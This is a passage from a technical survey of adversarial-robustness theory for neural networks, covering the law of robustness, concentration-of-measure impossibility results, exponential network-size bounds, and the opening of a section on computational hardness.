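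A smooth network with $N$ neurons is easy to build. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly at right angles to each other, so the caps $x_i\cdot x\ge 0.9$ around them do not overlap. The neuron $10\,[x_i\cdot x-0.9]_+$ outputs 1 at $x_i$ and 0 outside its cap. The sum of all $N$ neurons, each given the sign of its example's label, fits every example and has Lipschitz constant 10.

In a smaller network, several examples have to share a neuron. To give the same output at $m$ nearly perpendicular examples, a neuron needs a weight vector about $\sqrt m$ long, which makes the neuron steeper. Bubeck and colleagues' construction for shared neurons has a Lipschitz constant of about $N/k$, up to a logarithmic factor, which is larger than the conjectured $\sqrt{N/k}$.

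They proved the conjecture for $N\approx d$, and for polynomial activation functions in the smallest networks that fit the data. They also trained two-layer networks on 10,000 random examples in 10 to 5,000 dimensions and recorded the steepest slope at 1,000 random points. With $k=N$ the slope stayed roughly constant as $d$ grew, and with $k=10N/d$ it grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$. These results agree with the conjecture but are weak evidence for a lower bound, since training may not find the smoothest network that fits the data.

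### The general theorem and its proof

Bubeck and Sellke extended the law to almost any model with $p$ parameters. Their labels can be partly predictable. The *noise level* $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the label once the input is known, which is the squared error that even the best predictor makes on new inputs. For coin-flip labels it is 1. The theorem applies to models that fit the training set better than this. With high probability over the data, every model $f$ in the class satisfies

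$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\varepsilon
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{p}},$$

where $\gtrsim$ omits constants and logarithms. A two-layer network with $k$ neurons has about $kd$ parameters, which gives back $\sqrt{N/k}$. For 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions with random labels, a model with 100,000 parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10. Only at about 10 million parameters does the bound fall to 1.

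The proof is short if we take coin-flip labels and a perfect fit, and drop constants:

1. Fix one function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ before drawing any data. Isoperimetry means that $f$ is nearly constant on most inputs: the chance that $f(x)$ differs from its mean by $t$ or more is at most $2\exp(-dt^2/2cL^2)$, where $c$ depends on the distribution.
2. The mean of $f$ is at least 1 away from either $+1$ or $-1$. For that label, the chance that $f$ outputs it at a random input is at most about $\exp(-d/L^2)$. With $d=1{,}000$ and $L=10$, this is about 1 in 22,000.
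3. About half of the $N$ examples have that label, and the examples are independent. The chance that $f$ fits them all is therefore at most about $\exp(-Nd/L^2)$.
4. A list of about $\exp(p)$ functions approximates every model in the class. The chance that at least one function on the list fits the data is at most the length of the list times the chance for a single function, or $\exp(p-Nd/L^2)$. This is negligible unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{Nd/p}$.

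To handle models that don't fit the training data perfectly, Bubeck and Sellke split each label into a predictable part and noise. A model whose training error is below the noise level must correlate with the noise in the training labels. A smooth function is unlikely to do this because it is nearly constant.

The same argument also bounds the gap in ordinary generalisation. For models with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, the training loss and the loss on new, unaltered inputs differ by at most about $L\sqrt{p/(Nd)}$, plus a term of order $1/\sqrt N$. A small, smooth model cannot fit noise, so its training loss is a fair estimate of its loss on such inputs.

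### A matching construction

Bubeck and Sellke also show that the bound is nearly the best possible. Random points on the sphere are at least 1 apart with high probability, as long as $N$ is at most polynomial in $d$. Place a bump at each example:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,g(\|x-x_i\|),$$

where $g$ falls from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1 or sooner. With $g(a)=\max(0,1-2a)$, for instance, the bumps do not overlap, $f$ equals the label at every example, and its Lipschitz constant is 2. To specify $f$ we need the $d$ coordinates and the label of every example, which makes $N(d+1)$ parameters. These parameters are just the training set. When the labels are random, then, a smooth fit takes about as many parameters as there are numbers in the data, and storing the data is already close to optimal.

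A version with fewer parameters first projects the inputs to $p/N$ dimensions and stores the lower-dimensional vectors. The projection multiplies distances by about $\sqrt{p/(Nd)}$, so the bumps must be narrower by the same factor. The Lipschitz constant rises to about $\sqrt{Nd/p}$, which matches the lower bound. This works if the projection keeps at least about $\log N$ dimensions.

These sums of bumps are not two-layer networks. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* gives a two-layer ReLU network with $2N$ units and a Lipschitz constant below 5, but it is still unknown whether narrower ones can reach $\sqrt{N/k}$. The paper also reports a small test with 192 random examples in 24 dimensions, in which training penalised steepness:

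| Units | Lower bound $\sqrt{N/k}$, without constants | Steepest slope measured |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 96 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| 384 | 0.7 | 4.8 |

The networks became only slightly smoother as they grew. Being large enough for a smooth fit did not lead training to find one.

### What each assumption does

The factor $d$ comes from *isoperimetry*, which holds for high-dimensional Gaussians, spheres and cubes, and for surfaces with enough positive curvature, where $d$ is the dimension of the surface rather than of the space around it. Photographs of ten kinds of object probably do not follow a single distribution of this sort, so Bubeck and Sellke also allow a mixture of such distributions, provided that there are few of them compared with $N$. The constants in their proof are so large that, for a mixture of ten distributions with random labels, a guarantee at 95% confidence needs about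 740,000 examples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The number of distributions has to be limited because, if every example came from its own small region, far from the others, a smooth function could be constant on each region and still fit any labels.

Inputs can be somewhat less concentrated than the theorem assumes. Under an extra condition on the model's capacity, Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves the same rate when the tail in step 1 shrinks exponentially in $t$ rather than $t^2$. He also treats models with $K$ outputs, such as one score per class, for which the bound weakens by at most a factor of $\sqrt K$.

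*Label noise* is necessary because without it the class might contain a small, smooth function that is right everywhere. The law therefore applies only to models that have started to fit noise, not to those whose training stops at the noise level. Standard datasets have fairly little noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If random flips affected 3.3% of the labels in a two-class problem, $\sigma^2$ would be about 0.13, and a perfect fit at a given smoothness would require about an eighth as many parameters as it would with coin-flip labels.

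*Bounded weights* keep the list in step 4 finite. Without a bound, the digits of a single real number could encode a position in an arbitrarily long list of smooth functions. Bubeck and Sellke use this to build a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that fits at least three quarters of up to $2^d/100$ random examples. Its Lipschitz constant is only of order $d^{3/2}$, whereas the formula with $p=1$ would give a number exponential in $d$. But the network relies on a very artificial activation function, and they left open whether something similar is possible with ReLU networks.

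The trick fails for two-layer ReLU networks. Each hidden unit creases the function's graph along a flat surface, and most points on a crease lie on no other crease. If the unit's input weights are rescaled to length 1, the slope across the crease changes at those points by the unit's coefficient. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ has slopes between $-L$ and $L$, so the coefficient is at most $2L$ in size. Larger coefficients can occur only where several units share a crease and cancel, and merging those units removes them. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* uses this argument to prove the two-layer conjecture for ReLU units, up to a logarithmic factor.

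For deeper networks with $D$ layers and bounded weights, Bubeck and Sellke's bound is $\sqrt{Nd/(Dp)}$. The factor $D$ nearly disappears if the product of the layers' norms stays moderate. A weight that a convolutional layer reuses at many positions counts once, and weights equal to zero hardly count. Training a huge network and then pruning it therefore does not avoid the bound, because the original network's size affects the bound only logarithmically.

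### From the formula to MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared their formula with an experiment on MNIST by Mądry and colleagues, who started with a small network and doubled its size repeatedly. The smallest version had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. Each version was trained against PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3. Larger networks had lower loss on the attacked training images. Bubeck and Sellke read the robust test accuracy off the published plot. The accuracy jumps from about 10%, which is chance level, to about 90% at roughly $2\times10^5$ parameters, and reaches about 95% at roughly $3\times10^6$.

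To get a prediction from $Nd$, one has to choose a value for $d$. The number of pixels is too large, because images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke therefore use an *effective dimension*, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Data | $N$ | Dimension | $Nd$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all pixels | $6\times10^4$ | 784 | $4.7\times10^7$ |
| MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke's range | $6\times10^4$ | 15 to 150 | $10^6$ to $10^7$ |
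| ImageNet, all pixels | $1.4\times10^7$ | $2\times10^5$ | $2.8\times10^{12}$ |
| ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke's range | $1.4\times10^7$ | about 700 to 7,000 | $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ |
| ImageNet, a published estimate of dimension | $1.4\times10^7$ | about 40 | $6\times10^8$ |

For MNIST, the prediction of $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters overlaps with the upper part of the observed range. It is closer to that range than the old rule of one parameter per example, which gives about $10^4$ to $10^5$. But most of the rise in accuracy had happened by $2\times10^5$ parameters, or about three per training image. The prediction would match that figure only if the effective dimension were 3, but published estimates for MNIST are slightly above 10.

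The ImageNet prediction is less certain. Networks trained robustly on ImageNet by 2021 had $10^8$ to $10^9$ parameters, and Bubeck and Sellke raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not exist yet because networks were too small. With the published dimension estimate of 40, however, the formula gives a parameter count within that range. The prediction also depends on $N$, and the usual ImageNet training set of 1,000 categories has about 1.2 million images, less than a tenth of the number in the calculation.

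Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative" and give several reasons for caution:

- Nobody knows the right effective dimension. It also depends on scale, since a sphere of radius $r$ below 1 behaves as if it had dimension $d/r^2$. This is one reason to use a larger value than the published estimates.
- The noise level of real data is unclear. They tentatively equate it with the ordinary test error of a reasonably good model, a few per cent for MNIST.
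- The law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, but Mądry and colleagues measured robust accuracy on new images.
- The theorem uses the $\ell_2$ norm and the experiment used $\ell_\infty$.

The jump at $2\times10^5$ parameters may also partly reflect what PGD training can find in a small network.

### Other data and other measures of robustness

Wu and colleagues prove a bound without assuming isoperimetry. For any distribution of inputs in a ball of radius 1, and in any norm, fitting below the noise level requires a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/p}$. The factor $d$ disappears because, without isoperimetry, the chance that a smooth function is far from its mean need not shrink as the dimension grows. They suggest that a number of parameters proportional to $N$ might be enough for some data, and cite reports of robust fits on CIFAR-10 with $10^6$ parameters.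 That is 20 parameters per image, which is also consistent with the original law if the effective dimension is 20.

Their bound is weak for networks of realistic size. With CIFAR-10's $N = 50{,}000$ training images and $p = 10^7$ parameters, $\sqrt{N/p}$ is about 0.07, but any function that outputs $+1$ and $-1$ at two points of the unit ball has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.

A second bound from Wu and colleagues does not involve $p$, so it holds for models of any size. The Lipschitz constant must be at least of order $\varepsilon N^{1/d}$, because examples in a bounded space get closer together as their number grows. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, $N^{1/d}$ is 1.004, so the bound imposes no real constraint. If MNIST's effective dimension were 15, its 60,000 images would give a value of about 2.

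All these results use the Lipschitz constant, which is an unreliable measure of robustness for a classifier. A classifier usually computes a score and takes the label from its sign, so dividing the score by 1,000 makes the Lipschitz constant 1,000 times smaller without changing any labels. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the Lipschitz constant with *class stability*, the average $\ell_2$ distance from an input to the nearest point with a different predicted label. The average is over the whole data distribution, so it covers new inputs, but it also includes inputs that the network misclassifies.

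For a finite class of about $\exp(p)$ classifiers, with $p$ at least $N$, they prove that any classifier whose training error is $\varepsilon$ below the lowest true error in the class has a stability of at most about

$$\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{p}{Nd}},$$

or a term of order $1/\sqrt d$ if that is larger. When $p$ is close to $N$, the average distance to the decision boundary is therefore only about $1/\sqrt d$. To keep it constant as $d$ grows, $p$ must be of order $Nd$.

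Networks with continuous weights form an infinite class, in which a tiny change in the weights can flip every label. For example, with the score $w\tanh(x)$, all labels flip when $w$ passes through zero. For such classes, von Berg and colleagues prove a similar bound on the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. Rescaling the score does not change this ratio, which is never larger than the class stability.

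They tested the prediction on fully connected networks of different widths, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy. They also tested convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They estimated stability by attacking each input with larger and larger changes until the predicted label flipped. Stability rose with width and then levelled off. On MNIST it also rose in networks whose units output only 0 or 1, which the theorem for infinite classes does not cover.

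The eight-layer networks for CIFAR-10 had about 1.2 million to 36 million weights, which is more than $N$ but less than $Nd$ (154 million). The trend is in the predicted direction, but these networks had a test accuracy of only about 50%. The experiment also tested only ordinary training at each size, while the theorem limits what any training method could produce.

Bubeck and Sellke described the link between their law and robust generalisation as a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take it up with a simple observation. If a model with Lipschitz constant $L$ has a training loss of $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$, an attack of radius $\mu$ can raise that loss to at most

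$$\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+L\mu\big)^2 .$$

No model's loss on new inputs is below $\sigma^2$, even without an attack. So when a model memorises noise and $L\mu$ is small, its robust loss must be higher on new inputs than on the training set, a difference called the robust generalisation gap.

More and colleagues then bound how large this gap can be for smooth functions and get a Lipschitz constant of order $N^{1/d}$, as Wu and colleagues did. If they restrict the argument to functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on $\mu$. But none of their bounds depends on $p$, so the question of whether a larger network would generalise more robustly remains open.

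### Why √N parameters can suffice at tiny radii

Kim and colleagues' construction for tiny robustness ratios uses $\sqrt N$ parameters. This is consistent with the law that a smooth fit takes $Nd$ parameters, because their network only has to keep its label constant inside very small balls and can be extremely steep outside them.

The size of the weights also matters, because step 4 of the proof counts functions and so depends on the total number of bits in the weights. As with plain memorisation, $\sqrt N$ weights can store $N$ random labels only if each weight has a precision of about $\sqrt N$ bits. Bubeck and Sellke's bound on the weights normally contributes only a logarithm, but for weights this precise the logarithm is as large as $\sqrt N$.

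Counting bits also shows at which radius the law begins to matter for robust memorisation. Suppose a classifier robustly memorises random labels at radius $\mu$. Following von Berg and colleagues, take the distance from each input to the decision boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. Divide it by $\mu$ and cut it off at $+1$ and $-1$. The resulting function equals the correct label at every example and has Lipschitz constant $1/\mu$. Each classifier gives only one such function, so step 4 applies with the same count. For $B$ bits, the law becomes, up to constants,

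$$B\ \gtrsim\ N d\,\mu^2 .$$

Memorising the labels takes $N$ bits at any radius, so robustness requires more bits only when $\mu$ is larger than about $1/\sqrt d$. For random points on the unit sphere, $\mu$ and the ratio $\rho$ are of similar size. Kim and colleagues' lower bound on the width of the first layer also exceeds one unit once $\rho$ is above about $1/\sqrt d$.

At a fixed ratio, robust memorisation takes on the order of $Nd$ bits. Bubeck and Sellke cite a related 2019 result by Gao, Cai and colleagues that any class of models that can robustly fit all labels on all well-separated inputs has VC dimension at least of order $Nd$. For ReLU networks, this guarantees only that the number of parameters $p$ is at least of order $\sqrt{Nd}$, which matches Kim and colleagues' lower bound on non-zero parameters near $\rho=1$. The gap between $\sqrt{Nd}$ and $Nd$ parameters comes from how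 much information each weight may hold.

Kim and colleagues' lower bounds rely on specially arranged examples, whereas the law holds for almost every random sample, including samples whose points are far apart. Random labels on well-spread inputs are therefore enough to cause difficulty, even when the inputs aren't contrived. Photographs with mostly correct labels are neither contrived nor random, and a much smaller network might fit them smoothly.

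## When robustness on new inputs is impossible or needs exponential size

For any finite training set with $\rho$ below 1, some ReLU network is a robust memoriser. Robustness on new inputs is harder, because the classifier has to be right around every input the source is likely to produce, including those outside the training set. Theorists have described data for which no classifier can do this, and other data for which a robust classifier exists but no network of reasonable size can represent it.

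### Almost every point can be near an error

The case for impossibility rests on *concentration of measure*: in high dimensions, a set that fills half the space comes very close to nearly all of the other half. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, work this out for inputs on the surface of a unit sphere. Paint half of the sphere red, then also paint every point within distance $\mu$ of the red half, measured along the surface. In $d$ dimensions, the red share is now at least

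$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(d-1)\mu^2/2}.$$

A step of $\mu=0.1$ is short, given that two random points are about 1.4 apart in a straight line. With this step, the paint covers 55% of the sphere in three dimensions and at least 99.6% in 1,000 dimensions. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, it misses at most about one point in 7 million. A half-sphere is the best case, because an isoperimetric inequality, related to the property behind the law of robustness, guarantees that a red half of any other shape spreads at least as far.

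Any classifier that labels every point of the sphere gives at least one class, say "cat", no more than half of it. Other labels then cover at least half of the sphere, so in 1,000 dimensions the points labelled "cat" that lie more than 0.1 from any point with another label make up at most 0.42% of the sphere. If the real cats are spread evenly over a tenth of the sphere, at most 4.2% of them can lie in this region. The classifier gets at least 95.8% of them wrong, either as they are or after a change of at most 0.1. This limit applies however the classifier was built, so more data, a larger network or better training would not help.

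Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, reach a similar conclusion for images that a generator makes from random noise. The generator turns $k$ independent Gaussian numbers into an image, and its Lipschitz constant is $L$. If no class has more than half of the images, then for any classifier, a change of size $2L$ can alter the answer on over 80% of images. The proof uses the isoperimetric inequality to show that a short step in the noise usually changes the answer, and the Lipschitz constant limits how far that step moves the image. With the usual scaling, a typical image has a norm of about $\sqrt k$, so for $L=1$ and $k=10{,}000$ the change is about 2% of the image's norm.

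Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, make a weaker claim, which depends on the classifier's ordinary error rate. Their inputs lie on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the label says which sphere. If a classifier gets a share $e$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

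$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-e)}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. To double the distance, the error rate has to fall to about 1 in 600,000.

A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million of these points, made no mistakes on 20 million test points. A gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

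### Why photographs may escape

People are the obvious counterexample to the claim that robustness on new inputs is impossible. Changes that make a network fail on most photographs rarely alter a person's answer, and Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, count human vision as a classifier with very good, though imperfect, robust accuracy. But nobody has attacked people as thoroughly as networks, because nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system. People also supply the labels, so if a small change altered most people's answers, the correct label would arguably have changed too.

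Fawzi and colleagues take the point seriously and turn their theorem around: if human vision is robust, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very large $k$. The assumption of a smooth generator also sits badly with separated classes. A continuous generator produces a connected set of images, and two classes that together fill a connected set have no gap between them. Where there is a gap, the distance-based classifier of Yang and colleagues is robust. (The general form of the theorem allows generators that jump, but it then covers only changes larger than the jump.)

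The theorem also does not explain most of the observed fragility. Fawzi and colleagues estimated their bound for CIFAR-10 using a trained generator with $k=100$. By this estimate, a quarter of the images must be vulnerable to changes of at most 10% of a typical image's norm. The measured figure was 0.2% for an adversarially trained network and about 0.02% for ordinary networks. Even if the bound is somewhat loose, these networks were far less robust than it allows.

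The spheres task has a simple robust solution, which is to measure the distance from the origin and compare it with 1.15. This rule is correct under every change smaller than 0.15. The theorem does not apply to it, because its error rate is exactly zero. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose hidden units square their inputs. After a rotation of the input to coordinates $z_i$, the network computes $\sum_i\alpha_i z_i^2-1$, and it is right on both spheres exactly when every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1. With fresh examples throughout training, all 500 coefficients ended up in that range. With only a million examples, 325 of them fell outside it. The second network still made no errors on 20 million random points, because the wrong coefficients nearly always cancel in the sum, but an attacker can choose a direction in which they do not cancel.

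On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a set of errors whose average distance from an image was as large as possible. They found a half-space that contains 1% of the images and lies at an average $\ell_2$ distance of 6.59. A convolutional network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So an MNIST classifier could in principle become several times more robust without becoming more accurate.

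The sphere argument works only if the cats are spread widely enough. If they occupied less than about 1/236 of the sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the bound would be uninformative. Pal and colleagues prove that if any classifier is robust at radius $\mu$, at least one class must have nearly all its inputs in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with $d$. This concentration is not sufficient for robustness, since two classes could be concentrated in the same region, but it becomes sufficient if the regions for different classes are far enough apart.

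In one of their examples, the first class sits in a small cap around a pole of the sphere, with distances from the pole spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the second class is spread uniformly over the rest of the sphere. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the second class lies close to the equator, about 1.57 from the pole. Almost every input of both classes is therefore at least 0.5 away from a boundary drawn at distance 0.8 from the pole.

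Shafahi and colleagues noted this exception themselves, and a rough calculation suggests that it applies to photographs. Their theorem for images treats an image as a point in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Suppose that knowing the earlier values in a CIFAR-10 image narrows each new value to half its range, which is probably a cautious guess because neighbouring pixels are so similar. A class then fills at most $2^{-3072}$ of the cube, and the theorem implies nothing about $\ell_2$ changes smaller than about 18. For comparison, the closest two training images with different labels are at most 11.8 apart.

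In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the bound is weak even when the data are not crowded into small regions. Suppose ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube, and the classifier also assigns a tenth of the cube to each class. At the usual radius of 8 brightness steps, the bound then guarantees a misclassified point within that radius for only about 13% of a class's inputs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) concludes more generally that when the data are crowded into small regions, we cannot tell from theory alone whether adversarial examples are inevitable.

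A large number of pixels does not by itself make a task hard. Shafahi and colleagues replaced each MNIST pixel with a $b\times b$ block of identical pixels and proved that the best achievable $\ell_2$ radius grows by exactly the factor $b$, as the norm of the image does. Networks trained in the ordinary way were still much more fragile on the enlarged digits, which must be due to the training. They also compared MNIST at 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10, which has almost the same number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that more varied images reduce the best achievable robustness, which is plausible, but a harder learning problem would produce the same pattern.

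*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* finds that the set of images a trained network confidently assigns to a class has a dimension orders of magnitude higher than the set people see as belonging to that class. This was true of networks including those trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The paper attributes adversarial examples to this mismatch, but the finding describes only classifiers trained so far and doesn't establish a limit on other classifiers.

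### A robust classifier that no network can hold

The second kind of argument assumes that the classes are separated, so a robust classifier exists, and concerns how large a network must be to represent it. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that this size depends heavily on which of the two tasks the network must perform. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, except that the $O(k)$ in the last row includes a factor of $\log d$.

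| Task | Enough parameters | Necessary for some data |
|---|---|---|
| Robust on $N$ training examples, $\rho$ below ½ | $Nd$ | $\sqrt{Nd}$ |
| Robust on new inputs, separated classes | $\exp(O(d))$ | $\exp(\Omega(d))$ |
| The same, and a flat boundary separates the classes | $\exp(O(d))$ | $\exp(\Omega(d))$ |
| Robust on new inputs that lie on a $k$-dimensional surface | $\exp(O(k))$ | $\exp(\Omega(k))$ |

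The third row is the most surprising, because a linear classifier gets every unaltered input right and an efficient algorithm can learn it from a moderate number of examples. A two-dimensional version of the construction has points at the horizontal positions 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, each either slightly above height 0.5 (positive) or slightly below it (negative). The horizontal line at height 0.5 classifies them all correctly, but an attacker can move any point across it with a tiny vertical change. A robust boundary has to pass under the ball around each positive point and over the ball around each negative one, so it weaves up and down. The points are 0.25 apart, which leaves room for such a boundary at any $\rho$ below 1.

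In $d$ dimensions there are $4^{d-1}$ positions, and any pattern of highs and lows is possible. The point at height 0.5 in each position lies inside the ball around the data point there, so a robust classifier must give it that data point's label. If for every pattern some network with $p$ parameters is robust, then networks of this size can label these $4^{d-1}$ points in every possible way.

Different patterns may need networks with different layouts, so Li and colleagues embed all of them in one network with about $p^3$ parameters. Its VC dimension is at most about $(p^3)^2=p^6$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so $p^6$ must be at least about $4^{d-1}$. For CIFAR-10, this means $p$ must be at least about $10^{308}$. By a counting argument, the required size stays exponential even if the network may fail on a small constant share of the points. The same proof covers other kinds of model whose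 VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters.

A training set needs a much smaller network because the network has to handle only $N$ of these positions. It can store each one with about $d$ numbers, and its output elsewhere doesn't matter. For new inputs, it has to be correct across the whole region that the data may occupy. The general construction divides the cube into cells with sides of about $(1-\rho)s/2$, where $s$ is the separation, and stores roughly one value per cell. With ten cells per axis, there are 100 cells in two dimensions and $10^d$ in $d$ dimensions.

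In this example, a lack of data can also prevent robustness on new inputs, so the theorem does not isolate network size as the cause. If the pattern is random, a learner that has seen $N$ positions has no information about the pattern at the others, and can only guess there when attacked. With fewer than exponentially many examples, even a network of unlimited size would fail.

If images lie near a surface of much lower dimension $k$, as the estimates of their effective dimension suggest, cells are needed only along the surface. Li and colleagues' upper bound for this case is exponential in $k$ instead of $d$, but it covers only attacks that stay on the surface, whereas an attack on pixels will usually leave it. Their lower bound is of order

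$$\Big(s\sqrt{d/k}\Big)^{-k/2}.$$

This exceeds 1 only when $s$ is below $\sqrt{k/d}$. CIFAR-10's measured separation of 0.212 would require $k$ above about 138, and MNIST's 0.74 would require $k$ above about 430. The published estimates of $k$ are far lower, at about 10 for MNIST and 40 for ImageNet. So at realistic values of $k$, the theorem does not imply that either CIFAR-10 or MNIST needs an enormous network.

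### Accurate on new images, robust only on old ones

Adversarially trained networks typically classify unaltered new images well and attacked new images badly, even when they are almost perfect on attacked training images. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, explain this by comparing sizes. Assume that a network of moderate size, polynomial in $d$, classifies new inputs accurately but not robustly. Call it $g$, write $B_i$ for the ball around training example $i$, and define

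$$f(x)=\begin{cases}y_i & \text{if } x \text{ is in } B_i,\\ g(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the classes are separated by more than twice the radius, balls around examples of different classes do not overlap. Balls around examples of the same class may overlap, but they have the same label, so $f$ is well defined. It robustly memorises the training set and keeps both $g$'s accuracy and its fragility on new inputs. A ReLU network can approximate $f$ with about $Nd$ parameters on top of those for $g$, while a classifier that is robust on new inputs may need exponentially many. Across the huge range between these sizes, a network can reach zero adversarial training loss and still fail to be robust on new inputs.

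The comparison shows that $f$ does not need a large network, but training might find a different function. Li and Li also analyse adversarial training of a two-layer convolutional network on artificial data, where each input has one patch that carries the label and several patches of random noise. They prove that the network learns part of the signal, memorises the noise in each training example, and ends up with a robust error of about one half or more on new inputs. This failure comes from training rather than from a need for exponential size, because the noise is perpendicular to the signal and a single linear unit that reads the signal direction would be robust on every new input.

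The paper's experiments with real images also only partly fit the theory that robustness on new inputs needs exponential size. The experiments trained one network design at four widths on CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8 brightness steps. Robust training accuracy rose from 64% for the narrowest network to 99.6% for one ten times as wide. As the networks grew, the gap between training and test robustness stayed large at first, then slowly narrowed. If photographs resembled the worst case, a tenfold increase in width should hardly affect robustness on new inputs.

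### What a worst-case bound leaves open

Theorems of this type give equally pessimistic results for ordinary accuracy, where there is no attacker. Li and colleagues prove that for separated classes with no further structure, a network needs exponential size just to classify unaltered inputs correctly. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, prove that for some separated sources, any method that memorises its training set needs exponentially many examples to be accurate on new inputs. Since networks do classify new photographs accurately, photographs must have structure that these worst cases lack, as Yu and colleagues conclude.

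Their positive results also depend on how many balls are needed to cover all possible inputs, where each ball is centred on an input and has a radius a little under a third of that input's distance to the other class. If the training set is somewhat larger than this number, an efficient algorithm can build a memorising network with about $N^2d$ parameters that is accurate on new inputs. The number of balls may be exponential in $d$ or quite small, depending on the data distribution, and nobody knows how to compute it for real data. On CIFAR-10, the resulting networks were less accurate than ones trained in the usual way.

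Memorising the training data does not guarantee accuracy on new inputs. Yu and colleagues show that, for data distributions with bounded density, some network with about $\sqrt N$ parameters memorises all $N$ training examples but is right on at most 51% of new inputs, however large $N$ is. Memorising networks of any fixed width also fail on some distribution with enough dimensions. Robustness on new inputs requires ordinary accuracy on them, so the very small networks that theory constructs to memorise training sets are poor candidates for it.

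The exponential cost goes away under more favourable assumptions. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes separated classes, clean enough data, a small radius and a very smooth target function. It proves that networks with a number of parameters proportional to $N$ can then reach almost zero adversarial training loss and low robust error on new inputs. The construction uses knowledge of the data source, so it shows only that such networks exist. Whether photographs are smooth in the required sense is an open question, and it seems to be the main point on which the optimistic and pessimistic theorems differ.

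Human vision classifies photographs robustly, and a brain has far fewer than $10^{308}$ connections, so it is implausible that robust classification of photographs needs a network of size exponential in the number of pixels. A size exponential in a much smaller $k$ is harder to rule out, and the networks in use could still be too small to be robust.

We can conclude less from the theorems about text, where an attacker replaces a few words and small shifts in continuous coordinates have no direct equivalent. The closest result, by Shafahi and colleagues, covers attacks that change at most $m$ of an image's $d$ pixel values by any amount. If a class's density is at most $U$ times that of a uniform spread over the cube, such an attack can produce an error on at least a share $1-2Ue^{-m^2/d}$ of the class's inputs. With $d=1{,}000$ and $U=10$, changing 100 values is enough for 99.9% of a class.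 But meaningful sentences are a tiny fraction of all possible strings of words, so the equivalent of $U$ for text would be so large that the bound would be uninformative, as it is for photographs.

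## Computational hardness of finding a robust classifier

A robust classifier of moderate size may exist but take too long to find. Theorists have proved hardness results for three tasks: finding weights with which a network of fixed size robustly memorises a training set, proving that a trained network is robust around a given input, and learning from examples to classify new inputs robustly. The difficulty depends on the task, and a result about one rarely carries over to another.

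In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. If they are right, every efficient algorithm fails on some instances of an NP-hard problem, but NP-hardness is a worst-case property, so those instances may be rare.

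### Fitting a network of fixed size

Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether even a network with one hidden layer of two ReLU units can robustly memorise a given dataset at a given $\ell_\infty$ radius. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a dataset. The puzzle has $n$ variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause contains six terms, which are variables or negated variables, and a solution must make at least one term in every clause true. The puzzles are reversible, meaning that swapping true and false throughout a solution gives another solution, so every solution also makes at least one term in each clause false. Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is NP-hard.

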